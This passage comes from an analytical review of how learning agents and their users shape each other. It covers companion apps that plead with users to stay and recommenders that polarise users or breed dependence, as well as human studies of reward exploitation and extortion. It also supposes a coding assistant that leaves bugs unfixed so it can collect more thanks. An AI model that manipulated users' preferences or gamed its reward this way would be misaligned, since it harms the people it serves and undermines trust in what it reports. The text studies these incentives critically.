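The model treats b as fixed, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt that in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to versions of one chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. At the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cool ones more.

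If staying follows liking, s would fall and b would rise, and pleading would lose its advantage. But Kirk and colleagues also asked people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and their sadness grew, especially with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Sadness at parting would presumably make leaving less of a relief, which would lower r and favour staying. The two growth conditions could therefore move in opposite directions in the same person. We can't tell from the trial which effect would be stronger, because it measured feelings and not responses to a plea.

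In the same trial, people preferred moderately warm versions to the warmest ones, so the assumption that a stronger reply always holds more people may well be wrong. If strong pleas held only 25% of people, the agent would learn to favor mild ones.

Payoffs could also change with recent experience. Someone who has had no pleas for a month may find the next one touching, so pleading could return, become tiresome and fade again. Replicator dynamics allow such cycles. In Garrido-Merchán's example, rock-paper-scissors, the mix of choices cycles forever while the average reward stays constant, so a developer who looked only at the reward would think that learning had finished.

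The model also has no memory, so the app and the person are in the same situation at every goodbye. Most related theory makes a similar simplification. According to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), earlier studies mainly cover one-shot games, in which actions earn payoffs but don't change what the players face next. This assumption fails for chatbots that keep a record of their users. *The User-In-Context Framework* lists what such systems can pick up, including the topics a person avoids, the answers they ask the chatbot to redo and the point at which they stop. A companion app with this kind of record could plead only with people who had given in before, and q would then differ from person to person. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, giving the chatbot access to past conversations made no difference to how engaging,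 likeable or helpful people found it.

Under Cross's rule, any relief at all strengthens the act that brought it, so a person who stays out of guilt and regrets it would still become a little more likely to stay. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* fitted people's choices in laboratory games with a version of Bush and Mosteller's model in which outcomes below a fixed aspiration level weaken the act. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* gives the update rule for a similar version. If we apply that rule to someone who is equally unhappy about staying and about leaving, whichever act they choose becomes less likely, and s drifts towards 50%. That person would neither learn to leave nor give in completely.

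In the model, each person also has their own app rather than a policy shared with other users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger on pooled traffic from millions of users. Meta trained a separate model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and used these predictions, along with predicted thumbs-up reactions, to select training examples. This corresponds to "staying rewards the app" in the simple model, although the main reward came from annotators' preferences and the paper doesn't report on pleas. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, each version in the live test answered at least a million prompts.

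With pooled training, the s in the first growth condition is an average over all users. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users always stay after a plea and 700 never do, so s is 30%, and b is still 20%. Pleading then grows for all 1,000, and the 700 can't stop it by leaving every time. Pooled training also changes the timing of updates. Meta tested eight new versions on the public between July 2024 and April 2025, roughly one every five weeks, so a daily user would have said goodbye to the same policy dozens of times before it changed.

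Finally, the model assumes that users can't delete the app. Real users can, and they may want to after a needy or coercive plea, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. When users quit, the change in the average can look like learning. If half the users stay after 50% of pleas and the other half after 10%, the average is 30%. When the second half quits, the average rises to 50%, although no user has become more likely to stay after a plea.

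When a person quits, the app also loses their future sessions. With the starting numbers, a plea gains the app 0.1 extra stays per goodbye. Suppose each plea makes the person one percentage point more likely to quit, and that someone who doesn't quit would say goodbye 50 more times and stay after 20% of those goodbyes. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 50 × 0.2 = 0.1 stays, which cancels the gain. An app that learns only from whether the person stays tonight would still keep pleading, because its reward doesn't include the later loss.

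## Why training on reactions can favour changing the person

A developer could train the companion app on weeks of behaviour instead of one evening so that it takes lost sessions into account. But a reward that covers weeks can create an influence incentive, where the agent gets more reward by changing the person. Nobody has to intend the change, because the reward rises whether the agent serves the person better or the person becomes easier to serve.

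Suppose a podcast app scores a point whenever Nadia finishes an episode. She finishes 50% of history episodes and 30% of true-crime ones. Each true-crime episode she hears makes her five percentage points more likely to finish the next, up to 80%, while her taste for history stays the same. The app could end up turning her into a true-crime fan because its training counts later episodes, because its own recommendations shape the data it learns from, or because its developer keeps whichever version has the most engaged listeners.

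### Training that counts later reactions

If the app counts only the next episode, it plays history. Playing only true crime falls behind history over the first four episodes, catches up after nine and is ahead from the tenth, so training that counts ten or more episodes favours true crime from the start. To learn this, the app needs only a record in which long runs of true crime ended with more finished episodes, not a concept of Nadia's taste.

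Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a long-horizon recommender on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each session it made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it was rewarded for clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans designed the simulation so that the recommender could change users in one way, by showing them articles from the opposing side, which made them more likely to click on articles from their own.

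The recommender first showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, and inferred their politics from their clicks. It then switched to mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half of the session it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It learned the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, mostly got what they already liked.

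Kasirzadeh and Evans identify this kind of manipulation by comparing the learned policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change anyone's preferences. In that case, showing a left-wing user a long run of right-wing articles would lose clicks without gaining any later.

The manipulation brought hardly any more reward than a crude rule that recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept recommending the most-clicked one. Training still produced the polarising policy in every repeated run, so the existence of a harmless policy that gets about as much reward is not much protection.

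Long horizons can also favour making people dependent. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk and whose reward is the person's approval in each round. If ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, then after each message

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With ε at 20%, η at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, one message raises reliance to 27%, and a long run of them would take it to about 67%. Building reliance is an investment, so it pays only if enough rounds remain. In one of Oberman's examples, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does so in sessions of sixteen. A message can also build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so inspecting each piece of advice for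 harm would miss it. The model concerns an idealised adviser, and it leaves out changes in what the person wants.

### Training that counts only the next reaction

An app that counts only the next episode can still change Nadia's tastes, even though it gains nothing from what she will like later. Suppose now that she comes to like any kind of episode more as the app plays it, and that she starts out finishing 50% of history episodes and 48% of music ones. The app plays history because it scores slightly better. Her taste for history then grows, which raises its score further, so the app never plays music. Her tastes change here, whereas the person's tastes in the earlier example of the cooking videos may have stayed the same.

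Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, calculate how far such drift can go. A person's opinion x lies between −1 (against) and +1 (for). After a click on an item with position u, it becomes

new x = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

where x₀ is the opinion they started with, and α and β set how much the starting and current opinions count. Someone who always clicks on the same recommendation ends up between x₀ and u, with a weight of α/(1 − β) on x₀. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.3, a person who starts at −1 and reads only articles at +1 ends up at about −0.14, which is nearly neutral.

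The platform in this calculation repeats one recommendation and does not plan ahead. In their simulations, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also used a platform that usually repeats whichever item has earned the most reward so far and occasionally picks one at random. Items closer to the person's opinion earn more reward, so repeating an item tends to earn more as the opinion moves towards it.

People in the model can also defend themselves by clicking less whenever their opinions have moved too far. Opinions drift back towards x₀ when people stop clicking, so doing this can keep them close to where they began. It assumes that people notice when their opinions have moved, which may be harder than clicking less.

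*SimUSER* (2025) used 50 language models to simulate film viewers. When the recommender offered only action and horror, the simulated viewers came to rate those genres more highly, mostly after more than twenty pages of recommendations. The models' training data presumably includes many descriptions of people growing to like what they see often, so the result may reflect that data more than the behaviour of real viewers. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes more generally that simulations can explore hypothetical effects but rest on assumptions that may not hold outside them.

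### Choosing between versions

Suppose the podcast developer runs twenty copies of the app, and each counts only the next episode. By chance, a few copies play more true crime in the first weeks. If the developer compares all twenty after three months and keeps those with the most finished episodes, those few will probably be among them. The comparison therefore selects copies for their effects over three months, even though each copy is myopic.

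Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this effect experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a learner's own behaviour changes the data it later receives, for instance by changing who uses a website or what they like. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. They asked whether changing the training method could make a learner start acting on a hidden incentive while the reward stayed the same.

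They built a very simple test, based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays against its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | +½ |
| Defected | −1 | −½ |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting earns it half a point more now but lowers its next reward by a full point. Constant cooperation therefore averages 0, and constant defection averages −½. The learners had a discount factor of zero, so they should have ignored the next reward and defected. Cooperating counts as failure in this test because it gives up reward now to improve the learner's later situation, much as the podcast app does when it plays true crime to a history fan.

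Ordinary myopic learners passed the test, but many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners were more likely to fail when populations were large and replacement was frequent.

One reason is that copies can be selected on their performance over a longer period than a single choice. But learners failed even when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is benefiting from that earlier cooperation when the copies are compared.

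The same correlation can mislead a learner without any selection. In this test, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, mostly repeated its last choice. It therefore mostly compared the reward for cooperating after cooperating (0) with the reward for defecting after defecting (−½). It kept cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a specially chosen starting point that included one bad experience of defecting.

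Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Showing an article raised readers' interest in its topic, and readers became more loyal if they liked the top story. When population-based training selected the recommenders that best predicted clicks, readers' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Drift was built into the simulation, and selection increased it only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made earlier, largely worked as a remedy in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

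Companies do something similar when they compare versions of a product on live users and keep the best performer. If they judge a chatbot by how many people still use it after a month, they could select a version that changes its users, even if its training counted only immediate reactions. The strength of this effect would depend on how much the versions differ in how they affect people, which we can't learn from the experiments with toy learners.

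### Predicting a preference shift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way for a company to estimate how a new recommender would affect people before releasing it. They describe a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as another list, x. Engagement is uₜ·x, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

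Suppose Nadia's preferences for history and true crime are (0.8, 0.6). A history episode, (1, 0), gives an engagement of 0.8, and a true-crime episode, (0, 1), gives 0.6. If her preferences shift to (0.6, 0.8), the true-crime episode gives 0.8. Either set of preferences is equally good for a recommender that maximises engagement, provided it plays the genre she prefers.

Nobody can observe u directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on logs of what users saw and what they chose. The model predicts a person's next preferences from their history. The method has to assume a rule for how preferences turn into choices, and this rule gives the probability of each choice. Training adjusts the model until its predicted choices fit the logs. To test a new recommender, the researchers used the model to predict a person's preferences, simulated their choice from what that recommender would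 show, added the choice to the history and repeated the process.

Preferences also change without a recommender, so a company needs a baseline to compare against. Carroll and colleagues used two: the preferences people started with, and the "natural" shifts that would occur if a recommender showed items at random. They measure the distance from either baseline as

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where xₜ is the item the person chose under the new recommender, uₜ is their preferences under it, uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is their preferences under the baseline, and E is the average over possible outcomes. If Nadia picks true crime with preferences of (0.6, 0.8), and her baseline is (0.8, 0.6), that episode adds 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. D is large when people enjoy their choices much more than their baseline selves would have.

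To penalise such shifts, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender on the sum of three engagement scores for the same items, one under the person's current preferences and one under each of the two baselines. All the users were simulated. The table gives the average totals.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
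| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the sum, the long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so its lead is unsurprising and the individual columns are more informative. The long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but with items that the same people would have found worthless at the start. The myopic recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, but less far. The penalty kept people closer to both baselines, but the penalised recommender produced about 30% less engagement than the long-horizon one.

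These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which a company could hardly do with real ones. When Carroll and colleagues trained on the learned model instead, the penalised recommender still scored much higher, at 15.52 to 3.36. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, so a company that relied on it would have underestimated the problem.

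Carroll and colleagues also designed their setting so that a long-horizon recommender would manipulate users. They made people with certain preferences more predictable, and so easier to engage. The results therefore show that the method can detect manipulation, but estimating how common manipulation is requires evidence from real users.

### Whose preferences should judge the change?

The myopic recommender did less damage, but training only on immediate reactions is not always safer, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Clickbait wins a click now but loses trust later, and only training over a longer horizon accounts for that loss. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) raises the same problem for chatbots, whose users may approve of a reply before its harm appears.

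A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it leaves an agent too little time to recover the reward it gives up while slowly changing someone. For a simple class of cases, in which a person can change once and never change back, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon will always favour making the change if the average reward is higher by some fixed margin afterwards. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain continues at every later step.

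However, no choice of horizon settles whether a given change is bad. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content, though her earlier self would be horrified. The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences count.

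| Whose preferences count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that the final self approves of |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early wishes, and can still reward changing the person |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and some unwelcome influence remains |
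| The person's at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Often leaves the system little to do |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Those of a self that the designer considers the right one | The designer has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from that self |
| Those of every self the person could become, all of whom must prefer the system to its absence | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable option |

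Judging an assistant by the person's initial preferences can still favour changing them, even though it seems the safe choice. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but once he becomes one he will hate it. An assistant that serves his initial wishes would encourage him to become a poet and remain one, which would change his preferences and make him miserable.

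Training a long-horizon recommender to maximise clicks comes closest to judging it by the person's preferences at each moment. Training a chatbot on annotators' ratings is closer to judging it by their preferences at the end, because they rate an answer after it may have flattered or persuaded them. The penalised recommender from 2022 adds up scores based on the person's current, initial and "natural" preferences. This makes it hard to satisfy one set of preferences while completely neglecting another, but someone still has to choose how much weight each set gets.

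Requiring every possible self to agree is the most cautious option, though it still permits some influence. If Alice would prefer an assistant that teaches her to cook, with or without her health worries, then teaching her is fine. But a single possible self who objects can rule out an action, even if that self would exist only because of the system.

### Teaching and other welcome influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that influencing people's preferences is unavoidable because people form them through interaction, including with tools. Even asking people what they want can change the answer. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. Such influence can also be good. A piano teacher whose pupils never come to like anything new has probably failed. Schools and public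 health campaigns deliberately try to change what people want, and few of us think they should ignore a desire to smoke.

This is a good objection to treating every preference shift as damage, as the distance formula does when it penalises any departure from the baseline, but a weaker one to worrying about influence incentives. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them, because the first leaves people free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. A piano teacher may change a pupil's taste a great deal, but we would trust the teacher less if their pay depended on the pupil being unable to stop taking lessons.

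It is still hard to say which changes are welcome. In another example, Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob wants no such content beforehand and always wants it afterwards. They point out that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence seems desirable. A pupil who hates practising and later loves it might fit the same numbers, so a formula based only on how each self scores the outcomes can't separate the two cases. Kanwal and Tran want changes that, among other things, people endorse on reflection and that rest on good information. The second requirement matters here because Bob, once converted, might well endorse his conversion.

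Influence doesn't have to be strong to matter. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) report simulations in which AI systems drastically changed people's values despite having ten to a hundred times less influence than other sources. The simulated environments were very simple, but a weak influence could plausibly add up if it always acts in the same direction while others act in different directions.

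Most of this work models one person at a time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) instead studies whole populations, in which people differ and influence one another. That makes the baseline harder to define. If we want to know what Nadia would have liked without the podcast app, it isn't enough to imagine her deleting it, because her friends still use it and tell her about the murder podcasts they hear there.

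## Experiments in which an agent changes the person who trains or plays with it

Real people get bored, resent unfairness and use rewards in ways that an agent's designers didn't expect, while simulated users react as they were programmed to. A few experiments show how people respond when an agent learns from them, steers them or penalizes them for not cooperating.

### Cobot and its trainers

For five months in 2000, a program called Cobot learned from people who chatted in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could type a command to reward or punish it, and playful gestures such as a hug or a spank also counted a little. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe how the program learned each user's preferences separately and then combined those of whoever was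 in the room.

Cobot took 63,123 actions, and users rewarded or punished about one in twenty of them. Of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer. For most users, Cobot learned hardly any preferences.

The most active trainer, "User M", gave feedback on 594 actions and clearly preferred the roll call. In this word game, someone announces, for example, that they are tired of a news story, and everyone who agrees joins in. The policy that Cobot learned for M chose roll calls 99% of the time, and Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards them whenever M was in the room.

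User M then gave feedback less and less often, as did another dedicated trainer, User S. The average reward across all users fell over the five months. The total amount of feedback also fell, so the decline wasn't due to users punishing Cobot more.

Isbell and colleagues suggest two reasons. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could irritate them by September. Satisfied users also saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot for doing what they wanted.

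Extinction is another possibility. If M enjoyed seeing Cobot change in response to rewards, that enjoyment would have ended once Cobot chose roll calls almost every time, because another reward could make no visible difference. A later experiment counts somewhat against this. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues asked 57 students to give feedback to a program that was learning the puzzle game Tetris. Some knew they were teaching it, and others believed they were commenting on a recording. Both groups gave feedback about equally often, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by more than four to one. But these students were told to give feedback and did so for a single session, whereas Cobot's users could leave whenever they liked.

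The Cobot study had no comparison group, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Under any of them, an agent that learns its trainer's wishes well may end up with less reward than one that still makes mistakes. Long-horizon training could then favour an agent that never fully learns what its trainer wants.

### A Tetris agent that played worse when feedback thinned out

Knox and colleagues tested something similar in a second experiment, with an agent that played Tetris. In this game, the player fits together falling pieces of different shapes to complete horizontal lines, which then disappear. The students watched the agent place each piece and pressed one key to reward it or another to punish it. The agent learned from these key presses to predict how much the trainer would like each possible placement.

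The researchers randomly assigned 79 students to three versions of the agent.

| Version | Students | How the agent chose a placement |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19 | Always the one with the highest predicted feedback |
| Reactive | 30 | Worse ones when its own trainer's feedback thinned out |
| Yoked | 30 | Worse ones when another student's feedback thinned out |

The reactive agent tracked how often its trainer had responded lately, weighting each piece one-fifth as much as the next. If a trainer who had responded to every piece skipped one, this measure fell from 100% to 20%, and a second skip in a row lowered it to 4%. One key press then raised it to about 81%. The lower the measure, the more likely the agent was to pick a placement it predicted the trainer would dislike.

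Knox and colleagues called this misbehaviour and expected it to train the trainer. The agent would play badly when a trainer skipped a piece and play well again once the trainer pressed a key. If trainers pressed more often because doing so stopped the bad play, that would be negative reinforcement. However, an agent that plays badly also gives its trainer more to punish, so feedback could rise even if the trainer had learned nothing. The yoked control addresses this, because its trainers saw similar misbehaviour that didn't depend on their own key presses.

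In the full sample, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The greedy agents learned more than either the reactive or the yoked agents, clearing significantly more lines when the researchers froze what each agent had learned and had it play 20 games with its best moves.

The researchers then looked only at students whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines per game, arguing that deliberate bad play is hard to notice in an agent that already plays badly. This left 16 students in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others. In this subset, the reactive agents received the most feedback, followed by the yoked agents. The difference between the reactive and greedy groups was marginal (p < 0.1). The paper reports no significance test between the reactive and yoked groups, the comparison that would show whether the trainers had learned from the contingency.

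Filtering by success also undoes much of the benefit of random assignment. Sixteen of 19 students in the greedy group passed, but only a third of those in the other groups did, partly because removing one student also removed the student matched with them. People who can train a good player despite its repeated deliberate mistakes are probably unusually attentive, and might have pressed the keys more often with any agent. The full sample doesn't support Knox and colleagues' conclusion that they established a causal connection between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention.

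Even a clear result would have shown only half of a reinforcement loop. The agent learned to play Tetris from its trainer, but it did not learn to misbehave. The researchers programmed it to play badly when feedback was missing, and nothing the students did could make it misbehave more readily the next time. In a coercive cycle, by contrast, a child's tantrums grow because the parent gives in.

The misbehaviour also hurt the agent's learning. Knox and colleagues suggest that extra feedback on poor moves helps an agent tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, but the agent needs to tell the best move from the second best. They also suggest that frustrated trainers may have given worse feedback.

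### Rewards as messages

People who train an agent may be using rewards to communicate rather than to reinforce behaviour. A teacher who says "good" halfway through a pupil's long division usually means "that step is right, carry on". In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people use rewards this way, and what happens when the agent simply maximises them.

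Ho and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants her dog, Fido, to walk along a garden path into the house. She gives him a biscuit for each step towards the door. If Fido takes the biscuits to mean "this way", he soon reaches the house. If he only wants biscuits, he can get more by stepping back and walking the same stretch again. They call this a positive reward cycle, in which the agent returns to where it started with a net gain.

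Suppose a dog is four steps from the house, each step forward earns a biscuit worth 1, and each step back earns a scolding worth −0.5. Walking straight in earns 4. Stepping back and then forward again adds 0.5, so a dog with ten steps in a day can do this three times before going in and earn 5.5. With no limit on steps, the dog could keep adding to its total this way without ever going in.

How far ahead the dog looks makes a difference. At the last tile before the door, going in earns 1. Stepping back, returning and then going in earns

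−0.5 + γ + γ²

which is greater than 1 when the discount factor γ is above about 0.82. A myopic dog, with γ at 0, would walk straight in, because every forward step brings a biscuit and every backward step a scolding. The Tetris agent was myopic too.

The owner could remove the cycle by scolding harder, so that the punishment for a step back cancels the reward for a step forward, or by giving a biscuit only at the door. Ho and colleagues first tested whether people create such cycles. They showed people single steps by virtual dogs in a small garden and asked for feedback on a scale from a mild shock to treats. Feedback from 36 of the 39 people contained at least one positive reward cycle.

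In another experiment, 41 people trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of the feedback it received. Rewards for correct steps shrank over the days, much as User M's feedback to Cobot had, but were still positive after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days. The smaller rewards reduced the gain from walking in a circle, and by that point the gain from one long loop through the garden was no longer clearly above zero. However, this dog wasn't exploiting its trainers when they reduced their rewards.

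The most relevant experiments used agents that really learned. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each, two with virtual dogs and one with a virtual child who had to walk to the bathroom without stepping on the carpet. Two-thirds of the participants trained agents that maximised reward. The rest trained agents that treated feedback as evidence and worked out which target behaviour best explained it.

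Both kinds of agent learned to stay on the path. The agents that interpreted feedback as evidence usually also learned to go in, while those that maximised reward often walked back and forth collecting praise and biscuits.

The trainers did not correct the agents that exploited their rewards. They gave these agents as much for intermediate steps as they gave the others. In the first version, they gave slightly more to dogs that planned ahead, which were better at exploiting the rewards than dogs that learned by habit. In simulations, a trainer could teach the task to every type of agent by rewarding only entering the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden.

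Random moves by the dogs could have hidden the problem from their trainers, but removing those moves in the second version made no difference. Ten short training days may still have been too few for people to recognise the problem, and an owner who had watched a dog pace for a month would presumably stop rewarding it.

These agents exploited their trainers' rewards without having to change the trainers. The extra reward for dogs that planned ahead suggests that an agent's behaviour affects how people reward it, but nobody varied what followed each reward to test whether it made people give rewards more often. The problem could also arise with chatbots. If a user thanks a coding assistant for each bug it fixes, and long-horizon training counts the thanks as reward, the assistant could get more reward by leaving some bugs to fix later.

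People also seem to interpret the punishments they receive as messages. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones. A chatbot's complaint could therefore influence a user through what the user takes it to mean, even if the complaint isn't very unpleasant.

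### Teaching an algorithm to steer people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, reversed the roles by having a learning agent reward people. In their simplest task, a person repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward and a sad face if it didn't. The agent, which they call an adversary, had to get people to choose a particular square as often as possible.

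The adversary couldn't reward that square every time, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. It had to decide before each choice whether each square would give a reward. The totals alone gave no reason to prefer either square.

But people saw only the rewards for the squares they chose. Suppose someone picks the left square 80% of the time. If the adversary assigns all the rewards for both squares during this period, the person will collect about 20 of the 25 on the left and only 5 of the 25 on the right. In simulations, the adversary put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them.

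Training an adversary takes more interaction than real people can provide, so Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. They then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against this network. When they tested the adversary on 157 new people, it was slightly less effective than it had been on the network. The people chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the network.

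The researchers gave the adversary a fixed goal and compared the 70% with the even split one might expect from equal totals. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn from a model of people how to reinforce a choice it has been set to promote. The loop wasn't closed, though, because the adversary had finished learning before it met these people, and nothing they did could change its policy.

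Dezfouli and colleagues also built adversaries for a task that required people to withhold a response and for a game in which two players exchange money. One version of the adversary in the money game was designed to produce a fair outcome, so the method can also serve ends that people might welcome.

### Programs that extort cooperation

Coercion differs from the quiet steering in the two-squares task because the other party can notice it and resist. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) studied coercion in a game where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard scoring, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

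Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told that their opponent was a program. The program's probability of cooperating depended on the previous round. These are the probabilities for the stronger of two extortionate programs and the stronger of two generous ones.

| Previous round | Extortionate program cooperates | Generous program cooperates |
|---|---|---|
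| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
| Only the program cooperated | 0% | 18% |
| Only the person cooperated | 54% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

The extortionate program never cooperates after the person defects, and only sometimes cooperates after the person cooperates. Over a long game against it, a person who always defects averages 1 point per round, and one who always cooperates averages 1.9. Always cooperating therefore nearly doubles the person's score, but it raises the program's from 1 to 3.7. Against the generous program, a person who always defects averages 2.2 points per round and one who always cooperates averages 3, so the gain from cooperating is similar against both programs.

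People nevertheless cooperated in only 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs, compared with 68% with the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, while cooperation with the extortionate ones barely rose. By the end, a third of the people facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. The extortionate programs still beat each of their opponents on average, but earned less than the generous programs.

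Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as punishment. Against the stronger extortionate program, each ten-point drop in a person's cooperation rate cost the person about 1 cent a round and the program about 3 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. If people had responded only to relief and reward, the extortion should have worked better than it did.

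But extortion can work. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. When students knew this and played 500 rounds, their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred, and the program earned 30% more than the generous one. Neither playing a long game nor knowing the opponent was a computer was enough alone. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing continued to resist the extortion.

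People resisted extortion when it might have come from a person, but many gradually accepted it from a machine. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a computer. We would expect cooperation to rise if the program's cooperation reinforced the students', but the students may simply have worked out which choice earned them more.

The programs themselves never changed. These results suggest that if a program could switch to whichever strategy earned it more, it would move towards generosity in short games with people who didn't know what they were playing, and towards extortion in long games with people who did.

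Whether extortion persists also depends on what the extortioner is rewarded for. In theory, partners can discipline an extortioner by defecting until it earns more by being generous. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that extortion persisted among human volunteers when whoever finished ahead received a bonus. An agent rewarded for outdoing its user might likewise keep extorting even when this lowered its own total.

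### Which halves of the loop have evidence

These experiments differ in which of the two links in mutual reinforcement they left free to form.

| Experiment | Did the agent learn from these people? | What happened to the people? |
|---|---|---|
| Isbell and colleagues | Yes | They gave less feedback over time |
| Knox and colleagues | It learned Tetris, but not when to misbehave | No significant change in feedback |
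| Ho and colleagues, final experiments | Yes | They went on rewarding agents that exploited them |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | No, it had learned beforehand | They chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Hilbe and colleagues | No | They cooperated half as often with extortion as with generosity |
| Wang and colleagues | No | They came to accept extortion in long games with a known computer |

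There is good evidence that agents learn from people's rewards and that people change their choices in response to agents. No experiment in the table demonstrates both effects in the same agent and person. Cobot and the virtual dogs come closest, because both sides were free to adapt. But Cobot's users rewarded it less as it improved, which is the opposite of mutual reinforcement, and the people who trained the dogs mostly kept training them the same way.

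The agents may have had too little to offer. A virtual dog can give its trainer the satisfaction of seeing it reach the door, and Cobot could start a word game, but neither could praise people's poems or beg them to stay. Chatbots can do both, but the 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues fixed each chatbot's warmth in advance. It could therefore show how people changed over four weeks, but not whether their reactions would have made the chatbot warmer.

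## Recommender systems and their users

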